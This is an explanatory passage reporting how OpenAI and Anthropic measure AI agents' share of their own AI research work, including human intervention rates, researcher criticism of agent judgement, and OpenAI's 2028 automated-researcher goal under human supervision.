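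From January to July, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

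Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by how long the tasks would take people and based partly on Claude's own ratings, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. So at both companies, agents act over many steps and choose some experiments from results, while people decide which projects to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. The company says it does not yet know how to get safely from there to AI that fully improves itself.
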